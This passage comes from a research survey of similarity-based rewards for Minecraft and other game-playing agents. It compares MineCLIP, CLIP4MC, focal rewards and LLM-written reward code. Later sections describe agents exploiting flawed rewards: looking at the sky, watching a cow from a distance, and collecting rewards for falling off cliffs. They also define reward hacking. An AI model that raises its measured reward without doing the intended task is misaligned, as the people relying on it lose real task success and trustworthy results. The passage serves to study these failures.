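The MineCLIP agents lost less performance in the new scenes on every task. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the varied YouTube footage used to train MineCLIP's encoder. But the MineCLIP agents also learned by trial and error, so they had practised getting out of many awkward positions, while the other agents copied recorded actions and may not have known how to recover once they strayed from the recordings. The test does not separate the encoder's effect from the learning method's. It also does not measure how well MineCLIP's reward would guide training in the new scenes, because the agents did not train there.

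### One model as reward and judge

The four creative tasks had no success-only or hand-written reward for comparison. The agents learned from DELTA alone, and Fan and colleagues used the attention version of MineCLIP to judge whether the agents succeeded.

The next table shows the resulting success rates and each model's agreement with people. The F1 scores measure this agreement on the 200 labelled trajectories per task, half of them successes. A model that classified every trajectory as a success would score 66.7.

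| Task | Success rate: attention reward | Success rate: averaging reward | Success rate: CLIP reward | F1: attention | F1: averaging | F1: CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find Nether portal | 37.4 ± 40.8 | 89.8 ± 5.7 | 26.3 ± 32.6 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 48.7 |
| Find ocean | 33.4 ± 45.6 | 54.3 ± 40.7 | 9.9 ± 14.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.4 |
| Dig hole | 91.6 ± 5.9 | 88.1 ± 13.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 80.6 |
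| Lay carpet | 97.6 ± 1.9 | 98.8 ± 1.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 97.4 | 98.4 | 54.1 |

MineCLIP judged the sampled trajectories accurately, with F1 scores between 97 and 100. But training changes which trajectories occur, so these scores don't establish that it can replace a human judge.

Suppose MineCLIP mistakes a close view of a patterned wall for a newly laid carpet. If none of the 200 trajectories contains such a view, the mistake does not affect the F1 score. But an agent trained with MineCLIP's reward may come across the wall while exploring, and since walking up to a wall is easier than laying carpet, it would then do that in every episode. The success rate measured by MineCLIP would be near 100%, although the true rate would be zero. To detect this, people would have to watch the trained agents, especially in the episodes that MineCLIP scored highest.

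The judge and the training reward had more in common than the model they shared. The judge compared an episode's average reward with a cut-off, while training maximised the discounted sum of such rewards. If both used the same formula, the reported success rate measures how often the agent's own training objective exceeded a threshold, apart from the effects of discounting and episode length.

CLIP's results on the ocean task show that a model can classify existing trajectories accurately and still provide a poor reward. Its labels matched human labels with an F1 score of 98.4, but agents that learned from its reward reached the ocean in only 9.9% of episodes. On digging a hole, its F1 score was 80.6 and the agents' success rate was zero. Perhaps CLIP's score rose only at the end of the search and gave the agents no guidance before then. The agents may also have found other views that raised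 the score.

There is some evidence that agents trained with MineCLIP did not get high scores mainly by exploiting its errors. The attention version evaluated all the agents, including those trained on the averaging version. If agents had mainly learned to exploit the attention version's errors, those trained on it should have scored highest, but on three of the four tasks they scored lower than the agents trained on the averaging version. This evidence is limited because both versions were trained on the same videos and started from the same CLIP weights, so they may share many errors.

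The simulator offered an independent check on the carpet-laying task. It can report the agent's inventory, and because the agents had no action for dropping items, a living agent's carpet count could fall only if it placed one. The count could be used to identify agents that placed no carpet, but not to check whether a placed carpet was on the wooden floor as instructed.

MineCLIP was less reliable on more complex tasks. In the test on YouTube clips, the attention version scored 95.9 on riding a minecart and 85.0 on building a swimming pool. But it scored 63.7 on "build a house", which is lower than calling every clip a success would score if about half the clips were successes. The averaging version scored 37.4 on building a house, below the original CLIP's 52.9, but did better than the attention version on building a swimming pool. Fan and colleagues describe MineCLIP's judgments here as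 imperfect and call human judgment an important alternative.

Later work tested how well MineCLIP's judgments matched those of expert players on a wider range of attempts. For *MCU*, a Minecraft evaluation framework (2023; conference version 2025), Zheng, Lin and colleagues collected 500 trajectories from agents and human players on 60 tasks. Twenty expert players compared pairs of attempts at the same task, and the researchers checked whether MineCLIP picked the same attempt in the 236 pairs where the players had named one as better. MineCLIP's F1 score averaged 34.6 over five kinds of task. It scored 73.0 on mining, 44.0 on crafting and 0.0 on exploration, the category closest to finding a portal or an ocean.

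Ranking two attempts is harder than telling a clear success from a clear failure, so this result doesn't contradict the 2022 scores. The exact values are also somewhat doubtful. Random guessing between two attempts should score about 50, so a model with no ability to rank them would not score much lower. With 236 pairs spread over five categories, a few unusual pairs could account for a good part of the difference.

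On the same pairs, GPT-4o, a general-purpose vision-language model, averaged 84.0. Zheng and colleagues first had it write criteria for each task, then showed it one frame in every 30. Its weakest category was crafting, at 62.0, although a smaller open model scored 80.0 there with the same method. Zheng and colleagues attribute the weakness to the fine detail that crafting involves. *Creative Agents* (2023), a project on constructing buildings in Minecraft, similarly used GPT-4V to compare finished buildings, and asked people to make the same comparisons as a check. Using a judge separate from the training reward removes the most obvious conflict. But Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4o with people on existing trajectories, so their test, too, does not show how accurate it would remain if agents learned to maximise its score.

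### A new item, and no crafting

Fan and colleagues also tested whether these skills would help an agent collect a new item. They trained a single agent on all twelve tasks and then gave it the goal of obtaining string, which a spider can drop when it dies. The agent rarely succeeded at first, but after further training with MineCLIP's reward, it did better than an agent trained from scratch. Both agents learned to collect string from the same reward, so the results show the value of the earlier training but do not test the similarity reward against any other. The new task was also close to an old one, since the agent had already learned to fight spiders and mostly needed to learn to pick up the string.

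None of the experiments involved making an item. Fan and colleagues left crafting and inventory management out of the agents' 89 actions because the chosen tasks did not need them. The eight programmatic tasks include none from two of MineDojo's four categories, survival and crafting ever better tools. The results on milk and wool therefore concern only the last stage of obtaining an item, when the agent already has the tool and the animal is nearby. To make its own bucket, an agent would first have to mine iron ore, smelt it in a furnace and use a crafting table.

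## Further Minecraft tests: animals, wood and ore

An agent has to be within reach of a cow to milk it, so a similarity reward is most useful if it rises steadily as the agent approaches. Jiang and Lu (2024), in *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether MineCLIP's reward does this. In one milking episode, the agent got closer to the cow between frames 25 and 45, but the reward varied regardless of the distance.

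Jiang and Lu also ran trained agents on four hunting tasks, recorded 10,000 steps of each, and took the true distance to the animal from the simulator. The rank correlation between MineCLIP's reward and this distance was −0.37 with cows, −0.46 with pigs, −0.54 with chickens and −0.59 with sheep. A correlation of −1 would mean that the reward was always higher when the animal was closer, and 0 would mean no relation. These moderate figures may still overstate how well the reward tracks distance, because Jiang and Lu set the distance to infinity whenever the animal was out of sight. A reward that depended only on whether the animal was visible would therefore also have had a negative correlation.

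The same two researchers worked on two remedies. CLIP4MC, which they built with colleagues, is a retrained MineCLIP whose score depends more on how large the target looks. The focal reward uses MineCLIP, with its weights unchanged, to locate the target in the image.

### Target size as a stand-in for progress

A cow takes up more of the screen as the agent approaches it, so Jiang and colleagues used the target's size in view as a rough measure of progress. To measure this in hundreds of thousands of training clips without labelling them by hand, they altered MineCLIP's image encoder to compare the target's name with each small patch of a frame instead of the whole frame. They then drew a box around the largest connected region that matched and used the box's area as the target's size.

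At first they gave clips with small targets less weight in training. This didn't work, because the model still learned to separate true pairs of clip and text from false ones. They then mislabelled some of the clips on purpose. When the target is small, training sometimes swaps the clip with a random one from the same batch, which teaches the model that the true text does not match. The probability of a swap is

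$$P_{\text{swap}} = 0.5\,\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{A}{0.02}\right)$$

where A is the share of the image that the target's box covers. A barely visible cow has a swap probability of almost 50%, a cow that covers 1% of the image has 25%, and one that covers 2% or more has zero. The more often training denies a match, the lower the score that the model learns to give it, so distant targets end up with lower scores than near ones. In a frame of 160 by 256 pixels, 2% is a square about 29 pixels wide. Above that size the swaps make no further distinction, so they mainly affect the reward while the target is still far away.

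Jiang and colleagues also cleaned the training data. They retranscribed the narration with a better speech recogniser, cut each clip down to the segment that best matched its text, and kept half of 1.28 million pairs, preferring those with a large target in view. They also trained an ordinary MineCLIP on the cleaned clips to separate the effect of the cleaning from that of the swaps.

They then correlated each model's reward with target size over 5,000 steps of cow hunting, after a logarithmic transformation that spreads out the small sizes. The correlation was 0.81 for CLIP4MC, 0.66 for the ordinary MineCLIP trained on cleaned clips and 0.62 for the MineCLIP that Fan and colleagues had released. The sizes came from the same altered encoder that had labelled the training clips, not from measurements of true distance, so the 0.81 partly confirms that CLIP4MC learned its labels.

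### Easy items and hard hunts

The agents trained for a million steps, using each model's DIRECT reward multiplied by 0.1, plus a reward of 100 for success. The table gives success rates in percent, with the standard error over four runs.

| Task | Released MineCLIP | MineCLIP on cleaned clips | CLIP4MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 84.1 ± 0.5 | 84.4 ± 1.1 | 84.5 ± 2.0 |
| Shear wool | 73.2 ± 1.8 | 71.6 ± 3.5 | 74.6 ± 2.1 |
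| Combat a spider | 82.7 ± 2.5 | 75.4 ± 10.1 | 85.8 ± 0.9 |
| Combat a zombie | 57.4 ± 3.7 | 63.6 ± 8.7 | 70.4 ± 8.3 |
| Hunt a cow | 11.6 ± 11.1 | 17.3 ± 10.6 | 39.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hunt a sheep | 28.5 ± 16.7 | 33.0 ± 18.1 | 45.9 ± 7.2 |
| Hunt a pig | 1.5 ± 0.6 | 14.1 ± 10.6 | 30.6 ± 8.4 |
| Hunt a chicken | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 15.3 ± 10.6 | 26.1 ± 3.5 |

Results on the two item-acquisition tasks barely changed. An agent that reaches the cow with a bucket needs to press "use" only once, and agents trained with the released MineCLIP already learned this well. When hunted, an animal runs away after the first hit, so the agent has to approach it repeatedly, and a reward that rises with proximity helps each time. On the chicken task, agents trained with the released model never succeeded and tended to look at the sky.

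For hunting a cow, CLIP4MC made learning reliable but didn't raise the best result. The standard errors are more informative here than the averages. The released MineCLIP averaged 11.6% with a standard error of 11.1, which is possible only if one run reached at least 43% and the other three averaged 1% or less. CLIP4MC's four runs must all have ended between about 32% and 47%.

Part of the advantage may come from how the researchers picked their models. They trained CLIP4MC and the ordinary MineCLIP on cleaned clips for 20 passes through the data and kept the versions whose agents did best. They couldn't do this with the released MineCLIP. The comparison also includes no agents trained on success rewards alone, so an 84% success rate at milking doesn't show that any of the three similarity rewards was necessary.

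### The same reward with opposite results

The figures for the released MineCLIP are hard to reconcile with the 2022 figures. All the agents in the next table received both a MineCLIP reward and a success reward.

| Task | Fan and colleagues, 2022 | Jiang and colleagues | Jiang and Lu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 11.6 | 3.8 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 28.5 | 5.3 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 73.2 | – |
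| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 84.1 | – |

In 2022 hunting a cow was the best result of all and shearing a sheep one of the worst. In the later experiments it was the other way round. The experiments differed in at least these respects:

| | 2022 | Later experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | PPO with self-imitation and a penalty on jerky motion | PPO alone |
| Actions | One of 89 per step | One of 12 movements or camera turns, combined with "attack", "use" or neither |
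| Tasks per agent | Four | One, in the single-task experiments of Jiang and Lu |
| Animals nearby | Cows, sheep and pigs | Only the target listed by Jiang and colleagues; three kinds in Jiang and Lu |
| Weight of MineCLIP's reward | 1, according to Jiang and Lu | 0.1 in Jiang and colleagues, 1 in Jiang and Lu |

The prompts and the MineCLIP model may also have differed. Both later groups used long prompts that name the surroundings and the tool, such as "hunt a cow in plains with a diamond sword". DIRECT also depends on the negative prompts, which Jiang and colleagues don't list. They used the published MineCLIP weights, but the exact clips used to train that model were never published. They also trained a MineCLIP on 640,000 clips drawn at random, as Fan and colleagues described doing. Agents trained with its rewards hunted a cow in 4.0% of episodes and sheared wool in 68.5%.

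The success rate for hunting cows was 72 percentage points lower in Jiang and colleagues' set-up than in the 2022 set-up, and the rate for shearing was 61 points higher, although the reward was nominally the same. Replacing the released MineCLIP with CLIP4MC raised success rates by at most 29 points. Comparing success rates across papers therefore can't show which reward is better, and the 83.5% can't be credited to MineCLIP's reward alone.

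None of the three groups tested these differences separately. Self-imitation could explain why the 2022 agents hunted cows well, because it preserves rare successes. But the 2022 agents also used self-imitation when they hunted sheep, and they succeeded in only 8.1% of episodes. The simpler actions might explain why later agents sheared so well, since an agent can step forward and use the shears at the same time, but they should have helped with cow hunting too.

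The size of the success reward doesn't explain the failures either. With a discount factor of 0.99, a DIRECT reward weighted by 0.1 adds up to at most 10, while killing the cow earns 100. Jiang and Lu gave the MineCLIP reward a weight of 1, but their episodes lasted at most 200 steps, which limits its total to 87. In both cases, an agent able to kill the cow would have earned the most reward by killing it at once. But the agents hadn't learned how, and they could reliably earn reward by watching the cow from a distance.

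### Rewarding the place where the object appears

Jiang and Lu's focal reward starts by asking GPT-4 which object the agent has to aim at. For "harvest wool" the answer is a sheep. The altered MineCLIP encoder then compares every patch of the current frame with that word and with a list of other common Minecraft words. A patch counts as 1 if the target fits it best and has a probability of at least 0.2, and as 0 otherwise. This gives a map $m_t$ of where the target appears. The reward is the average of the map after multiplying it by weights that are highest at the centre of the screen:

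$$r^f_t = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{\text{patches}} m_t\, e^{-4.5\,(y^2/H^2 \,+\, x^2/W^2)}$$

H and W are the numbers of patch rows and columns, and y and x are a patch's vertical and horizontal distances from the centre, in patches. The agent receives five times this amount at each step, plus 100 for success.

Suppose the map has 10 rows and 16 columns. A cow that fills two by two patches in the corner earns the agent 0.03 per step. Turning to put the cow in the centre raises the reward to 0.12, and walking up until the cow fills four by four patches raises it to 0.46. If the agent then stood there for a 200-step episode, it would collect a return of about 40, still well below the reward for success.

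The centre of the view matters because the player can only use or attack what is under the crosshair. Giving the centre more weight also makes the agent choose one animal. In a test with two target animals, agents trained with the central weighting hunted a cow in 67.0% of episodes, compared with 14.5% for agents trained without it. Jiang and Lu suggest that without the weighting, an agent earns more reward by keeping both animals in view than by approaching either.

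The rank correlation between the focal reward and true distance was between −0.70 and −0.84 on the four hunting tasks, and it was closer to −1 than MineCLIP's on every task. The next table gives success rates in percent over four runs.

| Task | Success only | Success + MineCLIP | Success + focal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt a cow | 0.0 | 3.8 | 71.3 |
| Hunt a sheep | 2.5 | 5.3 | 68.8 |
| Hunt a pig | 0.5 | 2.3 | 58.3 |
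| Hunt a chicken | 0.5 | 0.0 | 29.5 |

This is much stronger evidence than a comparison across papers, because the agents differed only in their rewards. It shows that MineCLIP's weights contain the information an agent needs to hunt, although the similarity score for a whole clip does not provide it. Tracking distance well is not enough for success, though, since the focal reward had both its strongest correlation with distance (−0.84) and its lowest success rate on chickens. Jiang and Lu attribute the low rate to the chicken's small size, which makes it hard to aim at.

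The focal reward's advantage was less consistent for items. Jiang and Lu compared it with MineCLIP's reward and with the success reward alone on collecting milk, wool and wood, and published learning curves without final percentages. Agents trained with the focal reward did better at milking and shearing than those trained with MineCLIP's. The two did about equally well at chopping a tree, with three of four runs learning the skill under each reward.

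Trees don't move, so approaching one is relatively easy. To get a log, the agent must then attack the trunk for about six steps in a row. An agent that picks "attack", "use" or neither at random does this about once in 729 attempts, even if it keeps its aim. Neither reward rises while the agent is hitting the tree, so it can find the right sequence only by chance. Jiang and Lu think that self-imitation, or an algorithm that reuses old experience, might help.

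They also gave the map to one agent as an input and trained it on milk, wool, flowers and leaves together. When tested on items it had not trained on, the agent collected water in 46.5% of episodes, sand in 24.0% and dirt in 54.0%. Agents that received the target's name as text instead collected them in 25.8%, 2.5% and 9.5%. All of the agents had trained with the focal reward, so the difference shows the value of the map as an input.

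The focal reward loses part of the appeal of a language-based reward because it uses the noun in the instruction and ignores the verb. "Milk a cow" and "hunt a cow" produce the same reward until the agent succeeds, so the agent has to learn the difference from the success check. Jiang and Lu acknowledge this limitation, along with the difficulty of naming a target for a task such as building a house.

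### Items that require other items

An agent needs only a cow and a bucket to get milk. Making a stone pickaxe requires it to obtain logs, planks, sticks, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe and cobblestone in a workable order. Nottingham and colleagues built DECKARD in 2023 for multi-step tasks like the second.

Before training, DECKARD uses OpenAI's Codex, a language model for writing code, to predict the recipes of 391 Minecraft items. Codex got the ingredients and quantities exactly right for 55% of the items, and for 69% of the 37 that lead to better tools. DECKARD tries the predicted recipes in the game and corrects the ones that fail. Its policies for collecting items start from the 2022 model that imitated human players, and learn from a success reward plus a reward each time MineCLIP's similarity score reaches a new maximum.

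The researchers simplified the rest considerably. Crafting takes one action, so DECKARD has to learn only how to collect things. Each training episode starts with the required tool in the inventory, in a single world chosen so that the target is nearby. The agent also reads its exact inventory to decide which policy to use next. The tests used random worlds, where the agent had 1,000 steps to collect logs or sand and 5,000 to make anything else.

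DECKARD learned to make a stone pickaxe after 2.6 million steps of training. Without the predicted recipes, it took 32 million steps because it trained policies for an average of fifteen collectable items when it needed only logs and cobblestone. Both versions ended with the same success rates.

Another comparison tests the similarity reward more directly. The researchers trained a single policy for each target item for up to six million steps, starting from the same imitation model as DECKARD and using the same MineCLIP and success rewards. For logs and sand, which take one stage, this is equivalent to DECKARD. For items that take more stages, it failed completely. Rewarding views that match "stone pickaxe" gives an agent without wood no reason to look for a tree. The reward became useful only once DECKARD had divided the task into short searches for things the agent could see.

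### Reward code written by a language model

*Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the similarity score with a Python reward function that GPT-4 writes from a description of the task. In a second prompt, GPT-4 checks the code for mistakes. After the agent has trained with this reward function, GPT-4 examines the last 32 steps of ten failed attempts in a third prompt and suggests changes. The researchers fixed the size of rewards and penalties at 1 for success or a serious failure such as death and 0.1 for intermediate steps, so GPT-4 decides only what to reward and what to punish.

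The search for diamonds shows why the revisions matter. The first program rewarded movement, and the agent earned the reward by walking back and forth. GPT-4 changed the code to reward only reaching new places, and later added a penalty for having lava in view because many agents had burned to death. The agents then looked at the ceiling or the floor, which kept lava out of view but also kept them from finding diamonds. After another revision limited how far they could tilt their view, they learned to turn away from lava and continue searching.

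This reward requires information that MineCLIP does not. The code can read the distance and direction of the nearest block of each type in view, the agent's health, its past positions and any change in its inventory. The trained agent uses only images and its coordinates to act, so only training requires the extra information.

All the agents in the comparison first learned by imitating 153 hours of recordings from a hand-programmed player. The table gives success rates in percent.

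| Training | Find diamond ore | Reach a tree | Reach a cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.9 | 2.5 | 22.4 |
| Then success-only reward | 0.5 | 4.3 | 12.6 |
| Then MineCLIP reward | 40.5 | 65.6 | 44.9 |
| Then GPT-4's reward code | 45.2 | 73.4 | 56.3 |

In these three tasks the agent succeeds by getting within one or two blocks of the target, without having to obtain anything. This suits a similarity reward unusually well, and MineCLIP's reward did far better than the success reward alone on trees and cows. Underground, where tunnels look much alike, MineCLIP's reward hardly varied and the agents did little better than they had after imitation. GPT-4's reward code had an advantage there partly because it could penalize contact with lava. Without the analysis of failed attempts, the code reached 40.5%, the same as MineCLIP.

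Training with the success-only reward made the diamond agents much worse. Many ended up looking up, unable to break the rock in front of them. But training lasted only 256,000 steps and a single search could take 60,000, so a run might contain as few as four full-length attempts. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a success-only reward can achieve with more practice. Li and colleagues also don't report the spread between runs, so the smaller differences in the table are uncertain.

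Two further tests did involve obtaining items. Agents trained with the reward code killed a cow and collected its beef or leather in 40.8% of episodes, compared with 13.3% after imitation. In the full diamond task, which starts on the surface without tools, the researchers used reward code to improve the stages for logs, cobblestone, iron ore and diamonds. Success rose from 28.8% to 36.5% in forests. On plains, where trees are rare, the imitating agent could not find its first log, and success rose from zero to 28.1%. Neither test included agents trained with MineCLIP's reward or on success alone, so the evidence that reward code outperforms a similarity score covers only the approach tasks.

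### MineCLIP's reward combined with world models

More recent systems have kept MineCLIP's reward but changed the agent. *Open-World Reinforcement Learning over Long Short-Term Imagination* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) added the reward to LS-Imagine, an agent that learns inside a predicted world, as DreamerV3 does. DreamerV3's imagined sequences are too short for the agent to reach a distant tree.

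To let the agent imagine arriving somewhere, the researchers zoom in on part of the current image in 16 stages to produce a fake clip of walking towards it. MineCLIP scores the clip against the goal, for example "cut a tree". Repeating this across the image gives a map of the places worth approaching. Each map requires more than a thousand enlarged images, so a second network learns to predict the map directly from the frame and the instruction. When the map has a strong peak, the world model can skip the walk and simulate the agent already at its destination, with an estimate of the steps and reward in between.

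The map also provides a reward, weighted towards the centre of the view in the same way as the focal reward. LS-Imagine's agent receives

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{success}} + r_t^{\text{MineCLIP}} + \alpha\, r_t^{\text{map}}$$

where α sets the weight of the map. MineCLIP's ordinary reward depends on the 16 frames the agent has just seen, while the map rewards it for facing somewhere it has yet to go. The agent needs no distance sensor, only images. Li, Wang and colleagues report significant improvements over earlier methods on MineDojo tasks. Since LS-Imagine adds both a new reward and a new way of imagining the future, its overall advantage can't be put down to the similarity score.

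*Self-supervised Hierarchical Visual Reasoning with World Model* (May 2026) still combined a success reward with MineCLIP to train ResDreamer, another agent with a world model. The prompts had become very specific, naming the iron sword, the shield and the full set of armour. But the MineDojo tasks were fights with five kinds of monster, including spiders. These monsters approach the agent on their own, so the fights are a weak test of whether the reward can lead an agent to an item it has to find.

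## How agents exploit similarity rewards

Jiang and colleagues used the released MineCLIP to train agents to hunt chickens. The agents never killed one, and they tended to keep looking at the sky. Jiang and colleagues inferred that views of the sky earned a high similarity reward, and they blamed MineCLIP's training data, in which the narration often doesn't match the picture.

A very small error could cause this. Suppose the goal competes with three negative prompts, and a clip of empty sky scores 25 for "hunt a chicken" and 24 for each of the others. With a scaling factor of 100, the cosines differ by only 0.01, yet P is 0.48 and DIRECT gives the agent a reward of 0.23 per step. The agent can also keep the sky in view just by looking up, while a chicken may move out of view.

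However, Jiang and colleagues don't report the scores for sky views or how the similarity return changed during training. Agents can also look up for other reasons. In the diamond searches with reward code, many agents trained on success alone ended up looking up too, although they received no similarity reward. The comparison with the MineCLIP retrained on cleaner clips is better evidence because the architecture and the agents' learning settings stayed the same. Agents rewarded by the retrained model did kill some chickens, but their results varied so much between runs that even this difference is uncertain.

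### Noise, misleading rewards and reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in ways that do not accomplish the intended task. An agent can also fail because its similarity score is noisy, or because the score leads it to explore the wrong places. Each of these three causes requires different evidence.

| Failure | What happens | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy score | The score rises and falls for reasons unrelated to the task | Scores on fixed recordings, compared with true progress |
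| Misleading score | The score is consistently too high in some wrong situations, so the agent spends its time there | Where agents go and how often they succeed, with and without the similarity reward |
| Reward hacking | Training makes a behaviour common because it raises the score, although it doesn't do the task | Similarity return and true success over the course of training, and recordings of what the agents do |

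In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) plotted similarity rewards while a simulated robot arm pressed a button correctly. The reward was noisy and often fell as the arm got closer to the button. No agent was learning from the reward, so this test can't show whether an agent would hack it. If the errors average out, noise mostly slows learning, and more episodes can make up for it.

Reward errors in a consistent direction don't average out. Zhou and colleagues write that irrelevant actions often earn small positive scores, which an agent can accumulate instead of making progress. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 0.02 per step adds up to a return of about 2 over a long episode, twice a success bonus of 1.

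CLIP's embeddings of images from five robot tasks, each seen from three camera positions, grouped by camera position rather than by task. If Minecraft scores also depend on viewpoint, this matters more there, because the agent controls the camera and can change its view far more easily than it can complete a task such as killing a chicken.

In the MineDojo experiments, the reward from untuned CLIP led to worse results than the success reward alone. This is consistent with a misleading score, but it doesn't establish reward hacking, because the published success rates don't show whether the agents learned to earn more of CLIP's reward. An agent can hack a reward without intending to cheat, since PPO makes any action with a positive advantage more probable, whether the reward came from a real success or from an error in the score.

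### Similar wording and missing steps

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, looked for the source of such errors in cosine similarity itself and identified two weaknesses. Their agents follow a walkthrough, a list of instructions such as "climb down the middle ladder", and earn a similarity reward for the current instruction.

Sentences with similar wording can describe different outcomes. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share all but one word, so their embeddings may be close together, although the actions lead to very different states. Huang and colleagues call this state entanglement.

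Composition insensitivity concerns instructions with several steps. An agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine may get a high score just for picking up the tool. If the instruction is to turn off a machine before maintaining it, the agent may score just as well by doing the steps in the wrong order, even though that can break a safety rule.

To test for these weaknesses, the researchers took matching pairs of trajectory and instruction and altered one side:

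| Alteration | Example | Should the score stay high? |
|---|---|---|
| Negate the instruction | "Do not climb the ladder" with a clip of climbing it | No |
| Reverse the trajectory | The frames of a climb in backward order | No |
| Swap two steps | Instructions for A then B, with a trajectory of B then A | No |
| Cut the trajectory short | Instructions for A then B, with a trajectory of A only | No |
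| Cut the instruction short | An instruction for A, with a trajectory of A then B | Arguably yes |

The altered pairs still received high scores in all three games. Huang and colleagues treat this as a failure throughout, but when only the instruction is shortened, the trajectory still contains everything the instruction requires. The negation test is also somewhat removed from ordinary use, since few agents receive goals that begin with "do not", but it does show that the score can depend on the words "climb" and "ladder" without reflecting the meaning of the sentence. The tests with swapped steps and shortened trajectories are closer to what a learning agent might do.

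These weaknesses persisted even after Huang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on expert play from each game, using 80,000 training pairs each for two of the games and about 300 for the third. They also included altered pairs like those in the tests as examples of mismatches.

### Lower scores with a similarity reward

Huang and colleagues then trained agents with PPO in the three games. Crafter is a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fends off monsters. In their Minigrid task, the agent has to find objects in a set of rooms and touch them in the right order. Montezuma's Revenge is an old Atari game of ladders, ropes, locked doors and deadly falls.

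The experiments compared two similarity rewards, Pixl2R and ELLM-, with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Pixl2R scores the latest frame, and ELLM- scores how the scene has changed over the agent's trajectory.

| Added reward | Crafter | Minigrid | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain PPO) | 16.8 | 24.9 | 0.151 |
| Pixl2R | 9.4 | 12.4 | 0.142 |
| ELLM- | 10.8 | 19.4 | 0.150 |
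| Exploration bonus | 19.7 | 55.5 | 0.174 |
| Pixl2R and exploration bonus | 10.4 | 17.3 | 0.176 |
| ELLM- and exploration bonus | 11.8 | 30.9 | 0.178 |

These scores are not success rates. They combine an agent's success rates $s_k$, in percent, on N subtasks:

$$\text{Score} = \sqrt[N]{(1+s_1)(1+s_2)\cdots(1+s_N)} - 1$$

The formula favours agents that can do many things. An agent that completes each of two subtasks half the time scores 50, while one that always completes the first and never the second scores about 9.

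In Crafter and Minigrid, agents did clearly worse with a similarity reward than without one. In Minigrid, adding the similarity reward Pixl2R to the exploration bonus cut the score from 55.5 to 17.3. In Montezuma's Revenge, the similarity rewards made little difference, but the agents trained for 8 million frames, while mastering the game takes about a billion.

The Crafter result has another possible cause. Huang and colleagues gave the agents a fixed list of instructions for mining a diamond, and found that the list itself limited their performance. It didn't cover zombie attacks, for example. Some of the drop from 16.8 to about 10 may therefore come from following a rigid plan in a game that requires quick adjustments. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of wrong rewards.

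The researchers also mapped where agents received rewards during training. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent should fetch a key and leave the room, agents received rewards across large areas of the screen, including some for falling off cliffs. In Minigrid, many rewards arrived before the agent reached its goal, and many others arrived late or not at all, perhaps because the game's plain coloured shapes look so unlike the pictures CLIP was originally trained on.

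The rule for moving through the walkthrough made these errors worse. Once the agent has earned a total reward of 2 for an instruction, the next instruction replaces it. A reward for falling off a cliff therefore also counts towards finishing the instruction, and the agent may soon earn reward for step five without having completed step two.

In Crafter, about 98% of the rewards that the fine-tuned models gave on test recordings were correct, yet the agents did badly. The fine-tuning data came from expert play, and beginners get into many situations that experts avoid. The exact figures are doubtful, because the reported F1 score of 0.85 for one of these models doesn't match its precision of 0.98 and recall of 0.97.

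### False positive rewards and missing rewards

A false positive is a reward for behaviour that does not fulfil the instruction, and a false negative is a missing reward for behaviour that does. To find out which does more harm, Huang and colleagues built artificial reward models from the game's internal data and deliberately added errors.

In one experiment, agents did worse with false positive rewards than with false negatives. The false negative model left out the rewards for x% of the subgoals. The false positive model rewarded every subgoal but also gave a one-off reward of 0.1 at other locations covering x% of the map.

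However, the same x doesn't mean the same amount of error in the two models. Suppose a map has 1,000 locations and 20 subgoals worth 1 point each. With x at 10, the false negative model removes 2 points of reward, while the false positive model adds 100 wrong rewards worth 10 points total. The experiment shows that many small false rewards can do a lot of damage, but not that one false reward does more harm than one missing reward of the same size.

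A second experiment used three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. The "too generous" model also gave a small reward anywhere within a certain distance of a target, even at the bottom of a nearby cliff. The "any order" model rewarded later instructions before the agent completed the earlier ones. Learning speed is the area under the total-reward curve during training, so a higher number means the agent learned sooner.

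| Training | Learning speed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | – | 0% |
| PPO, accurate subgoal rewards | 0.287 | 100% |
| PPO, exploration bonus | 0.550 | 100% |
| PPO, exploration bonus, accurate subgoal rewards | 0.608 | 100% |
| PPO, exploration bonus, too generous rewards | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| PPO, exploration bonus, any-order rewards | 0.051 | 16.7% |

Huang and colleagues treat the agent with only an exploration bonus as the extreme case of false negatives, since it receives no subgoal rewards. It learned almost as fast as the agent with accurate rewards and much faster than agents given false rewards. In this comparison, missing rewards were therefore less harmful than false ones.

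But this depends heavily on the exploration bonus, as the first two rows show. Without it, removing every subgoal reward lowered the success rate from 100% to 0%. The researchers didn't test the flawed rewards on plain PPO, where they might still be better than none. In Fan and colleagues' milk task, for example, agents learned with the flawed DIRECT reward but not from success alone.

The recorded movements show how false rewards slowed the agents down. Agents with the overly generous model went to dead ends and fell off cliffs more often. Agents with the any-order model kept pursuing the reward for the final instruction, "walk left to the door", although they needed a key to open it. An agent that followed every instruction would still have earned the most reward, so the best policy had not changed. But the agents settled for a reward that was easy to reach, and even the exploration bonus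 rarely got them away from it.

With the any-order rewards, longer training or better exploration could in principle fix the problem. In the earlier cow example with a small success bonus, more training would only make the agent better at looking at the cow, because that is the best policy. Both count as reward hacking, but raising the success bonus changes the best policy only in the cow example.

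### The argument about overestimated states

Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect more harm from false positives. Let V\*(s) be the highest return that an agent can achieve from state s, and let h(s) be an estimate of that return based on the similarity reward. The estimate is pessimistic if, in every state,

$$\max_a \big(r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')]\big) \ge h(s)$$

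The estimated return for a state must not exceed the reward from the agent's best next action plus the discounted estimate for the state that action leads to. A false positive can break this rule. For example, if the estimate stays high after the agent falls off a cliff, no action from there can achieve the estimated return.

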